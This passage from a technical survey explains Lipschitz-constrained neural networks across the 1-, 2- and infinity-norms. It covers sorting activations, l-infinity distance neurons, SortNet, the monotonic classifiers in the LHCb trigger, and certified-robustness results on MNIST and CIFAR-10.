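| Infinity-norm | (1, −1) | (\|x\|, −\|x\|) | (1, 0) |
| 2-norm | (1, −1)/√2 | (\|x\|, −\|x\|)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |
| 1-norm | (1/2, −1/2) | (\|x\|, −\|x\|)/2 | (1, −1) |

The activation is the same in every row, and only the weights change with the norm. The infinity-norm network copies x into two units and later discards one of them. Copying doesn't increase the infinity-norm, because the largest absolute entry of (x, −x) is still |x|, but it doubles the 1-norm. The same weights therefore have a layer product of 1.41 in the 2-norm and 2 in the 1-norm.

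The other two networks differ only in how they divide the scale between the layers, and the product of each network's layer norms is 1 in all three norms. One layer in each network still exceeds the limit in the wrong norm. In the infinity-norm, for example, the layers of the last network have norms 1/2 and 2. With one hidden layer, no choice of weights keeps both layers at 1 in all three norms. Each layer would need a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1 to reach slope 1, and then the slope could never change sign.

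### Universal approximation for any input norm

The absolute value is only one function. Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks can approximate every single-output function with L_p ≤ 1 as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs, under two conditions on the weights:

- The first matrix has p→∞ norm 1.
- Every later matrix has infinity-norm 1.

The p→∞ norm of a matrix is the largest q-norm of any of its rows, where q is the dual exponent, because each output is the dot product of one row with the input. The 1→∞ norm is therefore the largest absolute entry, the 2→∞ norm is the length of the longest row, and the ∞→∞ norm is the largest absolute row sum. The first layer limits how much its output can change, measured in the infinity-norm, when the input changes by a given amount in the p-norm. The later layers use the infinity-norm throughout, and a single output has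 the same size in every norm, so L_p is at most 1 for these networks.

The example network shows what this arrangement can gain. Each ReLU is the larger of zero and its input, and both output weights are positive, so f is the largest of four linear functions:

f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂, −3x₁ + 3x₂, −x₁ + 5x₂).

A MaxMin network can compute the four functions in its first layer, compare them in pairs, keep the larger of each pair and compare those two. Every matrix after the first has a single 1 in each row, so its infinity-norm is 1. The rows of the first matrix are the four gradients from the table in the first section. Its 1→∞ norm is 5, its 2→∞ norm is √26 ≈ 5.10 and its ∞→∞ norm is 6, which are the exact values of L_1, L_2 and L_∞. The ReLU version of the same function had layer products of 9, 8.94 and 16. Dividing only the first matrix by 5, 5.10 or 6 brings the corresponding constant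 down to 1.

The general proof also builds functions from maxima and minima. It starts from a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result on approximating continuous functions. Under this variant, a set of 1-Lipschitz functions approximates every 1-Lipschitz function if it meets two conditions. First, the set contains the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two points x and y, and any two values that differ by at most the distance between x and y, some member takes the first value at x and the second at y.

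To see why, let g be the target and ε the allowed error. Fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a member that agrees with g at both x and y. This member is below g + ε in a neighbourhood of y. Because the input set is closed and bounded, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and the minimum of the corresponding members is below g + ε everywhere while still equal to g at x. This minimum is above g − ε in a neighbourhood of x. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods, for different x, cover the input set, so the maximum of the corresponding minima is within ε of g everywhere.

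MaxMin networks meet both conditions. A linear function whose gradient has q-norm at most 1 can match any two permitted values, by the same duality that gave L_p as a gradient norm. The maximum of two networks comes from running them side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs. Stacking the two first matrices leaves each row unchanged, so the p→∞ norm stays at 1. The later matrices become blocks on a diagonal, which also leaves the row sums unchanged. A final row (1, 0) selects the maximum, and (0, 1) selects the minimum. If one network has fewer layers, extra identity layers can make the depths equal, since sorting a sorted pair does nothing.

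The input norm appears only in the first matrix, so the same proof works for every p. The proof fails if every layer has a limit in the 2-norm instead, because stacking two matrices of 2-norm 1 can give a matrix of 2-norm √2. Similarly, stacking two matrices of 1-norm 1 can give one of 1-norm 2. In 2019 Anil and colleagues left open whether MaxMin networks with 2-norm limits throughout are universal for the 2-norm. In their experiments, they found no function that such networks failed to approximate.

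### How large the networks must be

Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) show in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* that three weight matrices are enough for universal Lipschitz approximation in the infinity-norm if the activation sorts the whole layer. Their construction uses the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a minimum of maxima of linear functions. The first layer computes all the linear functions and adds a different large constant to each maximum's group, so one sort orders every group separately. The second matrix picks out each group's maximum and subtracts the constants, and the second sort finds the smallest of these maxima.

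One step of the proof needs a repair. To match given values at two points, the proof uses linear functions whose gradient has infinity-norm 1, but L_∞ ≤ 1 requires the 1-norm of the gradient to be at most 1. A linear function whose gradient has a single nonzero entry, at the coordinate where the two points differ most, meets this requirement and still matches both values. The paper lists universality for the 2-norm and for general p-norms as open at that time.

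Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, bound the size of MaxMin networks whose first layer is limited in the 2→∞ norm and whose later layers are limited in the infinity-norm. Such networks can exactly represent every piecewise linear function with L_2 ≤ 1. If the function has m linear pieces on convex regions, 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 weight matrices and 3m² + m − 1 hidden units suffice, whatever the number of inputs. The example network's function has four pieces, so it needs at most five matrices and 51 units. The version above uses only three matrices and six units, because the function is convex and requires only maxima.

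To approximate every function with L_2 ≤ 1 on the unit cube in d dimensions to within ε, Tanielian and colleagues need a network of size of order (2√d/ε)^(d²). With ε = 0.1, this is about 640,000 for two inputs and 10^180 for ten. Sorting larger groups reduces the exponent only from d² to d² − 1. The gain is larger with one input, where groups of about 1/ε units reduce the size from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

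These are upper limits, so much smaller networks may be enough. A known construction for unconstrained ReLU networks needs a size of order ε^(−d) · ln(1/ε), but it does not keep the network's Lipschitz constant at 1. Han, Ji and Xv (2026), in *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods*, use constrained GroupSort networks in an error bound for solving partial differential equations with many variables. They caution that the required network sizes depend on the dimension.

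Training can also fail to find networks with tight bounds, even though they exist. Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on points from two interleaved spirals, with a penalty on the infinity-norm layer product, and compared the certified bound with the largest gradient on a fine grid. The comparison also included the semidefinite method of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang.

| Network | Certified bound | Largest gradient found | Ratio |
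|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9.22 | 2.91 | 3.17 |
| ReLU, semidefinite bound | 2.91 | 1.30 | 2.24 |
| Two layers, full sort | 5.85 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| Three layers, groups of ten | 6.36 | 5.29 | 1.20 |
| Four layers, MaxMin | 10.77 | 3.90 | 2.76 |

Sorting in large groups gave the tightest bounds, but the MaxMin network was hardly better than the ReLU network. On MNIST, two layers with groups of ten gave the best infinity-norm certificates of the sorting networks. These certificates were better than those from the semidefinite method, but not those from the convolutional networks of Wong and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues saw no overfitting in any experiment, so they blame the difficulty of optimization.

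Anil and colleagues found a similar difference between the norms in ordinary classification. They trained fully connected MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 units. With 2-norm limits, replacing ReLU with MaxMin reduced the test error from 1.54 to 1.25 per cent. With infinity-norm limits, the corresponding errors were 2.28 and 2.25 per cent, so sorting brought no gain. But when they trained for a large margin under infinity-norm limits, the MaxMin networks had better accuracy and larger margins than the ReLU networks.

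The paper's condition for certifying a radius ε is too weak. It requires a margin above L_∞ · ε/2, but the radius formula in the first section requires a margin above 2 L_∞ · ε, so the paper's condition would make every certified radius four times as large as it should be.

### Why orthogonal layers belong to the 2-norm

Sorting preserves the size of a change, but a weight matrix can still shrink it. In the 2-norm there is a convenient remedy. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, and Anil and colleagues prove that restricting the weights in this way loses nothing for functions whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. In a network that computes such a function, one can set all singular values of every weight matrix to 1 without changing the output. To train with such matrices, they repeatedly replace A by

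(3/2) A − (1/2) A Aᵀ A,

which moves every singular value towards 1.

The effect is visible in trained networks. When L_2 was limited to 10, the largest observed stretch in the MNIST networks was about 8 with ReLU and close to 10 with GroupSort. In a harder test, networks had to learn a cone of slope 1 in 128 dimensions, and the best possible score was 1. Three-layer networks scored 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with MaxMin and 1.00 with a full sort.

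No comparable family of matrices exists for the 1-norm or the infinity-norm. If a square matrix preserves the 1-norm of every vector, it maps the diamond-shaped unit ball onto itself and so sends corners to corners. Its columns are the images of the corners on the positive axes, so each column has a single nonzero entry, either 1 or −1, in a different row from the others. Such a matrix is a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and flips some signs. Transposing the matrix gives the same result for the infinity-norm, and a classical theorem extends it to every p-norm other than the 2-norm.

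For n units there are only 2ⁿ · n! signed permutations, and none combines two inputs. They are isolated from one another, so gradient descent cannot move gradually between them. Other orthogonal matrices combine inputs, but their 1-norms and infinity-norms can be large. A rotation by 45 degrees has a 1-norm and an infinity-norm of √2. A random orthogonal matrix with 1,024 rows has an infinity-norm above 25, so each such layer would multiply the product of infinity-norms by more than 25.

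The universal networks avoid the problem because they only need to preserve the size of the gradient as it passes back from the output, rather than preserve every vector. In the MaxMin version of the example network, the later layers select one entry at a time, so the gradient is always a single row of the first matrix. Other activations can help similarly, and a later section describes several that suit a particular norm.

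Tanielian and colleagues prove their limits on network size for infinity-norm weights but train with orthonormal weights, which generally violate the infinity-norm constraint and satisfy a 2-norm bound instead. Their experiments still show the benefit of sorting. They trained networks to learn sin(15x)/15, which has Lipschitz constant 1, from 100 noisy samples. Unconstrained ReLU networks fitted the noise and reached a constant of about 2.7. ReLU networks with orthonormal weights had constants well below 1 and predicted worse than GroupSort networks with the same kind of weights.

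### A bound on each derivative separately

The 1-norm is useful when the inputs are separate measurements and each needs its own limit. In *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) designed a 1-norm classifier for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. LHCb studies particles that contain a heavy quark, such as a beauty quark. These particles typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, and the detector reconstructs the point of decay from the tracks of the decay products.

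LHCb cannot store all its data, so a system called the trigger decides in real time which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest. A classifier trained on simulated collisions learns to reject decay points very far from the collision, because in the simulation most of these come from particles that struck the detector material. But an unknown long-lived particle would also decay far away, and it does not appear in the training data. The physicists therefore wanted the classifier's score never to fall when certain inputs rise and all others stay the same.

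For a network g with one output, L_1 is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. The bound L_1 ≤ λ thus limits each partial derivative to the range from −λ to λ, independently of the others. Let I be the set of inputs that should never lower the score. Kitouni and colleagues define

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ_{i∈I} x_i.

For each input in I, the partial derivative of f is that of g plus λ, so it lies between 0 and 2λ. Increasing such an input therefore cannot decrease the score, even far outside the training data. However, the robustness guarantee is weaker, since L_1 for f can be as large as 2λ. In the example network, L_1 is 5 and the derivative in x₁ takes the values 0, 2, −3 and −1. Adding 5x₁ changes them to 5, 7, 2 and 4, and L_1 rises to 7.

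Kitouni and colleagues state that the construction works only with a 1-norm bound. Monotonicity alone would also follow from L_2 ≤ λ or L_∞ ≤ λ, because these bounds too keep every partial derivative of g between −λ and λ. But they also limit the combined size of the derivatives, so f cannot be flat in two of the chosen inputs at once. That would require both derivatives of g to equal −λ, giving the gradient a 2-norm of at least √2 · λ, which violates L_2 ≤ λ, and a 1-norm of at least 2λ, which violates L_∞ ≤ λ.

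To enforce the bound, they use GroupSort and keep the product of the layers' 1-norms at or below λ. Each of the m layers may have a 1-norm of at most λ^(1/m). If a column's absolute sum exceeds this limit, they scale down only that column. Networks trained slightly better this way than when the whole matrix was divided by its largest column sum.

The universality theorem suggests a different arrangement, with a 1→∞ limit on the first layer and infinity-norm limits on the later ones. The 1→∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of the weight matrix, so with a limit of 1, every unit in the first layer could give every input a weight of 1. Under the 1-norm limit that Kitouni and colleagues use, the absolute weights from each input to all the units must sum to at most 1. If one unit adds up all the inputs with weights of 1, the other units must have weights of zero. The proof by Anil and colleagues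 does not cover networks with 1-norm limits throughout.

### The classifier at LHCb

The first published version was for the first stage of the trigger and had four inputs: the total transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam) of two particles, a measure of how far their tracks pass from the collision, the quality of the fitted decay point, and its distance from the collision. In a simplified test with two inputs, an unconstrained network increasingly rejected decay points farther from the collision, so it kept a smaller share of genuine heavy particles with long lifetimes. According to *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), a monotonic decision-tree model solved this problem but had a jagged boundary, which can complicate later analysis. The monotonic Lipschitz network produced a smooth boundary.

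*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the networks for the trigger's second stage. In Run 3, the data-taking period for which LHCb rebuilt its trigger, the detector reads out 30 million collisions a second. The trigger must reduce the data rate from about 4 terabytes a second to 10 gigabytes a second. One network classifies decay points that produce two charged tracks, and another classifies those that produce three. Both have hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 units.

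The two-track network has nine inputs. Its score can never fall when any of four inputs increases: three measures of transverse momentum and the smaller of two measures of how clearly the tracks miss the collision point. The three-track network has 17 inputs, and its score is monotonic in seven of them. The designers rescaled all inputs to a similar range and chose λ separately for each network, so that changes within the detector's measurement error do not alter the score much.

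The construction above bounds the effect of a measurement error. Suppose every rescaled input of the two-track network is off by 0.01. The four monotonic inputs can each move the score by up to 0.02λ and the other five by up to 0.01λ each, for a total of up to 0.13λ. If a candidate's score is above the threshold by more than that, the error cannot cause the trigger to reject it. The 1-norm limits each input's influence, but the effects of a calibration fault that shifts all the inputs at once can still add up.

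Delaney and colleagues tested the two-track network on a simulated type of beauty decay left out of the training data. They compared it with an unconstrained network of the same size, at thresholds that kept 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the decays overall. The monotonic network kept more of the decays that occurred far from the collision and about as many of the rest. Its efficiency dropped somewhat at the largest distances. Flight distance is not one of the monotonic inputs, and the remaining inputs can look more like background at those distances. These results are preliminary and come from simulation, so they do not measure how the trigger performs in operation.

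LHCb adopted the method. Kitouni and colleagues call it the primary data-selection algorithm for Run 3, and *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* reports its use on a data stream of about 40 terabits a second. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023) describes it as the replacement for the boosted decision trees used in the two earlier runs. Delaney and colleagues report that both second-stage networks are part of the experiment's online software and their combined output takes up most of that stage's bandwidth. In 2023 the collaboration was also studying Lipschitz networks for reconstructing tracks, identifying leptons and rejecting false tracks.

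## Distance networks and SortNet

Sorting networks keep the weighted sums of ordinary neurons and change only the activation. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum itself. Their neuron measures the infinity-norm distance between its input x and a weight vector w, and adds a bias b:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

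The output is small when x is close to w, so the weight vector acts as a template. Distance is already nonlinear, so the network needs no separate activation. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the network predicts the class with the smallest output.

### A certificate of half the margin

By the triangle inequality, moving the input from x to y changes its distance to w by at most ‖x − y‖∞. All the neurons in a layer receive the same input, so each output changes by at most this amount. The infinity-norm of the change in the layer's output is the largest of these changes, so the layer has Lipschitz constant 1 however many neurons it contains. A stack of such layers also has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certified radius is half the margin.

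This holds for any weights, so training doesn't need to enforce a constraint, and certification takes one forward pass. There is also no matrix norm to estimate. In 2-norm networks, power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, and Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

The gradient of a distance neuron has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, at the coordinate where x and w differ most. By the chain rule, each output of the network has a gradient of the same form almost everywhere. A distance network therefore cannot exactly represent even (x₁ + x₂)/2, whose gradient is (1/2, 1/2).

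It can still approximate every single-output function h with L_∞ ≤ 1 on a bounded set. Zhang and colleagues prove this by placing a grid with spacing ε over the inputs and taking the largest value of

h(z) − ‖x − z‖∞

over all grid points z. No term exceeds h(x), because h cannot change faster than the distance. The grid point nearest to x is at most ε/2 away, so its term is at least h(x) − ε. The maximum is therefore within ε of h(x). Distance neurons can also compute maxima: if every weight is −c for a large enough c, then ‖x − w‖∞ − c is the largest entry of x. The construction needs only two more neurons per layer than there are inputs, but its total size grows like (1/ε)^d.

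The example network has L_∞ = 6, so a distance network can approximate f/6 to within any error η on a bounded set. At (0, 1.2), f/6 equals 1 and the decision threshold is 1/2. The distance network therefore certifies a radius of at least 0.5 − η, and the exact infinity-norm radius is 0.5.

### Why 2-norm distances do not compose

A single neuron that computes ‖x − w‖₂ + b also has Lipschitz constant 1, but a layer of them does not. Suppose all weights and biases are 0, and two such neurons receive one number x. Their outputs are (|x|, |x|), and a neuron in the next layer turns them into √2 · |x|. Every further layer with two such neurons multiplies the slope by √2. With infinity-norm distances, the second layer returns max(|x|, |x|) = |x|, so the slope stays at 1.

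Giving the neurons different weights does not avoid the problem. When x is far from all the weight vectors, the directions from them to x are almost parallel, so a step along these directions changes every neuron's output by nearly the step's full length. A layer of n neurons that compute p-norm distances therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly n^(1/p) in the p-norm, whatever its weights. For 5,120 neurons, the constant is about 72 in the 2-norm and 5,120 in the 1-norm. Dividing the outputs by n^(1/p) would restore the constant of 1, but it would also shrink a signal carried by only a few neurons by that factor at every layer.

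Other researchers had already built networks from 1-norm distances. AdderNet, for example, uses them to reduce computation. Zhang and colleagues point out that such networks give no comparable robustness guarantee.

### Training with a growing p

Distance networks are hard to train because each neuron's gradient is nonzero for only one of its weights and one of its inputs. When Zhang and colleagues trained them from random weights with standard methods, fewer than 1 per cent of the parameters changed in an epoch (one pass through the training data).

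They therefore trained with p-norm distances and let p grow. For finite p, the size of the i-th gradient entry is

(|x_i − w_i| / ‖x − w‖ₚ)^(p−1).

If one coordinate is half as far from its weight as the farthest coordinate is, it receives half as much gradient when p = 2, 1/128 as much when p = 8, and practically none when p = 1,000. During training, p increased exponentially from 8 to 1,000, and the last few epochs used true infinity-norm distances. The finished network is an ordinary distance network, so its certificate does not depend on how it was trained.

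Distances are never negative, so the outputs of a distance network drift upwards from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues corrected this with the shift from batch normalization, but left out the rescaling because it changes the Lipschitz constant. They also initialized one weight of each hidden neuron to −10. This usually makes that coordinate the farthest one, so the neuron starts out by outputting one input plus a constant, and adding layers does little harm.

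A six-layer distance network certified 33.30 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 8/255. Adding a small ordinary network on top raised this to 35.42 per cent. An input change of size ε moves each output of the distance layers by at most ε, and interval propagation then bounds how much changes of that size can affect the ordinary network's output. But the need for ordinary layers raised doubts about whether distance neurons were the better design.

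### The effect of the loss function

In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, the same group (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the shortfall to the hinge loss used to train the earlier networks, which is max(θ − margin, 0) for each image. A threshold θ of just over 16/255 should be enough to certify a radius of 8/255. The earlier paper used 80/255, and much smaller thresholds gave worse results even on the training images. With θ at 80/255, only 1.62 per cent of the training images ended with a margin above θ.

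The growing p explains this failure. The p-norm of a vector with d entries can be up to d^(1/p) times its infinity-norm, so a layer that computes p-norm distances on d inputs can have an infinity-norm Lipschitz constant of up to d^(1/p). At p = 8, the upper bound for the whole six-layer network is 568, so a margin of 80/255 guarantees a radius of only 0.07/255. At p = 1,000, the bound is about 1.05.

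Large margins early in training are thus easy to reach and are weak evidence of robustness. As p rises, the margins shrink sharply, and almost every image's margin falls below the threshold. The hinge loss is then linear in the margin for nearly all images, so training maximizes the average margin regardless of the radius to be certified. Training for 4,000 epochs did not solve the problem.

The new loss combines two terms:

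λ · cross-entropy(s · scores) + min(max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1).

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no threshold, so it keeps enlarging margins while p is small. A distance network cannot rescale its own scores, so training also learns the scaling factor s, which does not affect the predictions. The other term is a hinge loss capped at 1, which has no gradient for misclassified images. This term therefore concentrates training on images the network can still make robust. The cross-entropy coefficient λ decays towards zero as p grows, which moves the emphasis from accuracy to certified robustness.

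With the same architecture, this loss raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.94 to 54.12 per cent at 2/255, from 33.30 to 40.06 per cent at 8/255, and from 19.28 to 29.04 per cent at 16/255. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 56.80 to 54.30 per cent in the 8/255 experiment. The ordinary layers on top were no longer necessary, and much of the earlier weakness was due to how the networks were trained.

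### Boolean functions and elementwise activations

These results did not explain why distance neurons work so much better than weighted sums. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation using Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They considered networks in which every weight matrix has infinity-norm at most 1 and every activation acts on one unit at a time and has Lipschitz constant at most 1. The activation need not be increasing, so the absolute value is allowed.

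The majority function of three inputs illustrates the argument. Its value changes when the number of 1s goes from one to two. Six pairs of inputs differ in a single coordinate and have different majority values, such as (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Each coordinate is the one that differs in two of these pairs.

For any unit in the first layer, the sizes of the changes in its output over all six pairs add up to at most 2(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|), because the activation cannot enlarge a change. This total is at most 2, since the unit's absolute weights sum to at most 1. Each input to a unit in the next layer therefore changes by a total of at most 2, and that unit's absolute weights also sum to at most 1, so its output changes by a total of at most 2. By the same reasoning, the bound holds for every later layer, including the class scores.

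With two classes, the totals for the two scores over the six pairs add up to at most 4, so on at least one pair the difference between the scores changes by at most 4/6 = 2/3. If the network classifies both inputs in that pair correctly, this difference changes sign between them. The margin is then at most 1/3 at one of the inputs, and the certified radius there is at most 1/6.

For d inputs, the same argument limits the radius of networks with elementwise activations to 1/(2d) for every Boolean function that depends only on the number of 1s and is not constant, including AND, OR and parity. With 784 inputs, the limit is 1/1,568. A nearest-neighbour classifier achieves a radius of 1/2, because any two different Boolean vectors are 1 apart in the infinity-norm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the limit helps to explain the poor results of networks with elementwise activations on MNIST, whose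 pixels are mostly black or white. But the theorem covers specific Boolean datasets, so it does not prove a limit for images of digits.

Order statistics, such as the maximum or the median, avoid the limit. The median of three numbers has L_∞ = 1 and changes by 1 on each of the six pairs, for a total of 6, whereas the total for a unit in the network above is at most 2. In a weighted sum, a total weight of 1 is divided among the inputs in advance, but in the median all the weight is on whichever input is in the middle. Subtracting 1/2 from the median gives a score that computes the majority with a certified radius of 1/2.

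A related theorem shows that, on the unit cube, every network with elementwise activations differs from a given order statistic by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some point. The constant function 1/2 has a maximum error of 1/2, so for large d a network of any size can hardly do better than a constant. The theorem goes further than the result by Anil and colleagues for increasing activations, because it covers all activations with Lipschitz constant 1. It also answers an open question from work on activations with three linear pieces, which suffice for functions of one variable but not for the maximum of two variables.

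MaxMin networks can represent order statistics, but only if they are deep enough. With M layers and d inputs, a MaxMin network has an error of at least 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d, provided M is at most log₂ d. For four layers and 784 inputs, the bound is 0.495. Earlier experiments in the infinity-norm had used no more than four layers.

MaxMin networks need a depth proportional to d to represent every Boolean function of d inputs. The proof shows that a MaxMin network for a Boolean function needs no weighted sums, and removing them leaves a circuit of two-input gates. A circuit with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, while most Boolean functions need at least about 2^d/d gates.

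Two layers of distance neurons are enough to represent any Boolean function or order statistic, but the theorem limits only the depth, and the network may be very wide. For example, one way to compute the median of d inputs (for odd d) is to take the maximum of every group of (d + 1)/2 inputs and then the smallest of these maxima, and the number of groups grows exponentially with d. The comparison with shallow MaxMin networks therefore holds in principle, but gives little information about which functions a network of practical size can learn.

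### SortNet

Zhang and colleagues combined sorting, weighted sums and distance neurons in a network they call SortNet. Each unit computes

w · sort(σ(x + b)), with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1.

Here b is this unit's own bias vector, σ is an elementwise activation with Lipschitz constant 1, and sort arranges the entries from largest to smallest. Adding b, applying σ and sorting do not increase the infinity-norm of a change, and the 1-norm limit on w means the final sum does not either. SortNet therefore has L_∞ ≤ 1, and its certified radius is again half the margin.

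The unit becomes a distance neuron with weight vector v when σ is the absolute value, b = −v, and w = (1, 0, …, 0). It then returns the largest |x_i − v_i|. The distance neuron's bias moves into the next layer's b, or into a bias on the final output.

GroupSort followed by a weighted sum is also a special case if the inputs are bounded. Here σ is the identity, and b keeps the groups apart during the sort, as in the construction by Cohen and colleagues. Using b this way adds a fixed amount to the weighted sum, which a later bias can remove.

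Sorting thousands of values separately for every unit would make training slow. The practical version of SortNet fixes the weights at

w_i = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1,

so each entry in the sorted list counts ρ times as much as the one before it. If the entries are nonnegative, a random calculation then gives the correct result on average. Keep each entry with probability 1 − ρ, replace the others with zero, and take the maximum. The i-th largest entry is the maximum if it survives and the i − 1 larger entries do not, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), exactly the weight it should have.

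SortNet's training method resembles dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The method replaces sorting with a maximum, and different coordinates receive the gradient on different passes. With ρ = 0 and the absolute value as activation, SortNet becomes a distance network. On CIFAR-10, with the same training method, a positive ρ gave much better certified accuracy than ρ = 0.

### Certified accuracy in 2022

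The main competing methods at the time trained ordinary networks on bounds from interval propagation, sometimes combined with linear bounds. The table gives the percentages Zhang and colleagues reported, with accuracy on unaltered images first and certified accuracy second. For each radius, the interval column shows whichever of these competing methods had the highest certified accuracy in their comparison. The distance networks use the improved loss, and the SortNet column shows the best version of SortNet.

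| Dataset and infinity-norm radius | Interval-based training | Distance network | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84 / 97.95 | 98.93 / 97.95 | 99.01 / 98.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 98.56 / 93.20 | 98.46 / 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.52 / 53.97 | 60.61 / 54.12 | 67.72 / 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 54.30 / 40.06 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.71 / 17.64 | 12.57 / 11.04 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
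| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 16.23 / 8.73 | – | 14.79 / 9.54 |

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in every row, but some of the differences are tiny. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its lead over the distance network is 33 of the 10,000 test images. Its lead over interval-based training at the same radius is more than five percentage points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. On the two ImageNet datasets and at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best SortNet also had ordinary layers on top, so its certificate partly relies on interval propagation.

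SortNet's advantage depends on the radius. COLT, which certifies ordinary networks with a mixed-integer solver, reached 60.5 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255 and 78.4 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, both well above SortNet. It took about 28 hours to certify the test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet. At 8/255 COLT's certified accuracy was only 27.5 per cent. The 2021 paper on the improved loss had already found that distance networks were strongest at larger radii. It argues that a global Lipschitz limit helps less at small radii, while the networks remain difficult to train.

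SortNet was also fast to train. On ImageNet, its smaller version took 715 seconds per epoch and certified 9.02 per cent of images, while the interval-based network took 16,269 seconds and certified 8.73 per cent. All these networks still misclassified many unaltered images, including nearly half of those from CIFAR-10 in the 8/255 setting.

The 2022 figures do not show which method leads in 2026. Much of the work on Lipschitz networks since then has focused on the 2-norm, and every layer type in the main table of the 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues bounds the Lipschitz constant in that norm. Converting a 2-norm robustness certificate to the infinity-norm divides the certified radius by about 55 for CIFAR-10 images.

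Training data have changed too. Brau and colleagues report that adding artificially generated images has raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points, and that doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about five. The distance networks used only the original images, with random crops and flips. A fair comparison between methods from 2022 and 2026 would train both on the same data.

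### The norm or the architecture

Published certified accuracies tend to be higher in the 2-norm than in the infinity-norm. One possible explanation is that the infinity-norm is harder and no architecture would close the gap.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of radii. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a 2-norm ball with the same volume as the infinity-norm ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of about 0.84. The common 2-norm benchmark, 36/255, is about one sixth of that. Volume is only a rough measure of difficulty, but the two benchmarks require different amounts of robustness.

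Much larger certificates are also possible in the infinity-norm, as the distances Huster and colleagues measured for most images already suggested. According to figures Zhang and colleagues cite, even the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.212 apart. This would allow a radius of 0.106 around every image, more than three times 8/255. For MNIST, the possible radius is 0.369, compared with the usual benchmark of 0.3.

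A distance network with two layers can achieve these radii on all its training images. Each neuron in the first layer stores one training image and measures the distance to it. In the second layer, the neuron for class j uses a weight C for images of that class, a weight of 0 for the rest and a bias of −C. If C is large enough, this neuron's output is minus the distance to the nearest image of class j. The network predicts the class with the largest output, and the margin at a training image is at least the distance between the classes.

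This network needs only one hidden neuron per training image, far fewer than the general approximation theorem requires. But it has the same weakness as the lookup function of Huster and colleagues, so it shows only that neither the norm nor the architecture prevents robust classification of the training set.

In experiments with the infinity-norm, the architecture made a large difference. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a MaxMin network certified 2 per cent of the test images, while a distance network certified about 93 per cent.

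The norm nevertheless affects which architectures work, as the formula that Pintore and Després used for max-pooling illustrates:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½ (x₁ + x₂) + ½ |x₁ − x₂|.

In the 2-norm, a network with absolute-value activations can compute the maximum of two inputs with every layer at norm 1. It rotates the inputs to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂)/√2, applies the absolute value, and adds the results with weights of 1/√2. A bias keeps the sum x₁ + x₂ positive, so the absolute value leaves it unchanged. Repeating this for pairs gives the maximum of any number of inputs, so the network can compute OR with a certified 2-norm radius of 1/2. In the infinity-norm, the same kind of network cannot achieve a certified radius above 1/(2d).

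The dataset and the best possible radius are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how the layers interact with the norm. This also explains why, as Zhang and colleagues remark, MaxMin can represent more functions than the absolute value in the infinity-norm, although the two are equally expressive in the 2-norm.

Randomized smoothing depends on the norm in a similar way. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, which usually gives a 2-norm guarantee that holds with high probability. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, smoothing certified 62.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at an infinity-norm radius of 2/255, more than any other method, but at most 25.3 per cent at 8/255. A sharp loss is expected in theory, because smoothing cannot give useful infinity-norm certificates beyond a radius of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

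The objection therefore only partly explains the low scores. Several methods that work well in the 2-norm fail in the infinity-norm, but distance neurons and sorting recover much of the loss. Better bounds would add little for SortNet. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it classified 41.50 per cent of images correctly under attack and certified 40.39 per cent, so even an exact verifier could add at most 1.11 percentage points. A larger gain would require a more robust network. SortNet's main model for CIFAR-10 was fully connected, and Zhang and colleagues suggest convolutional versions, which suit images better, for further work.

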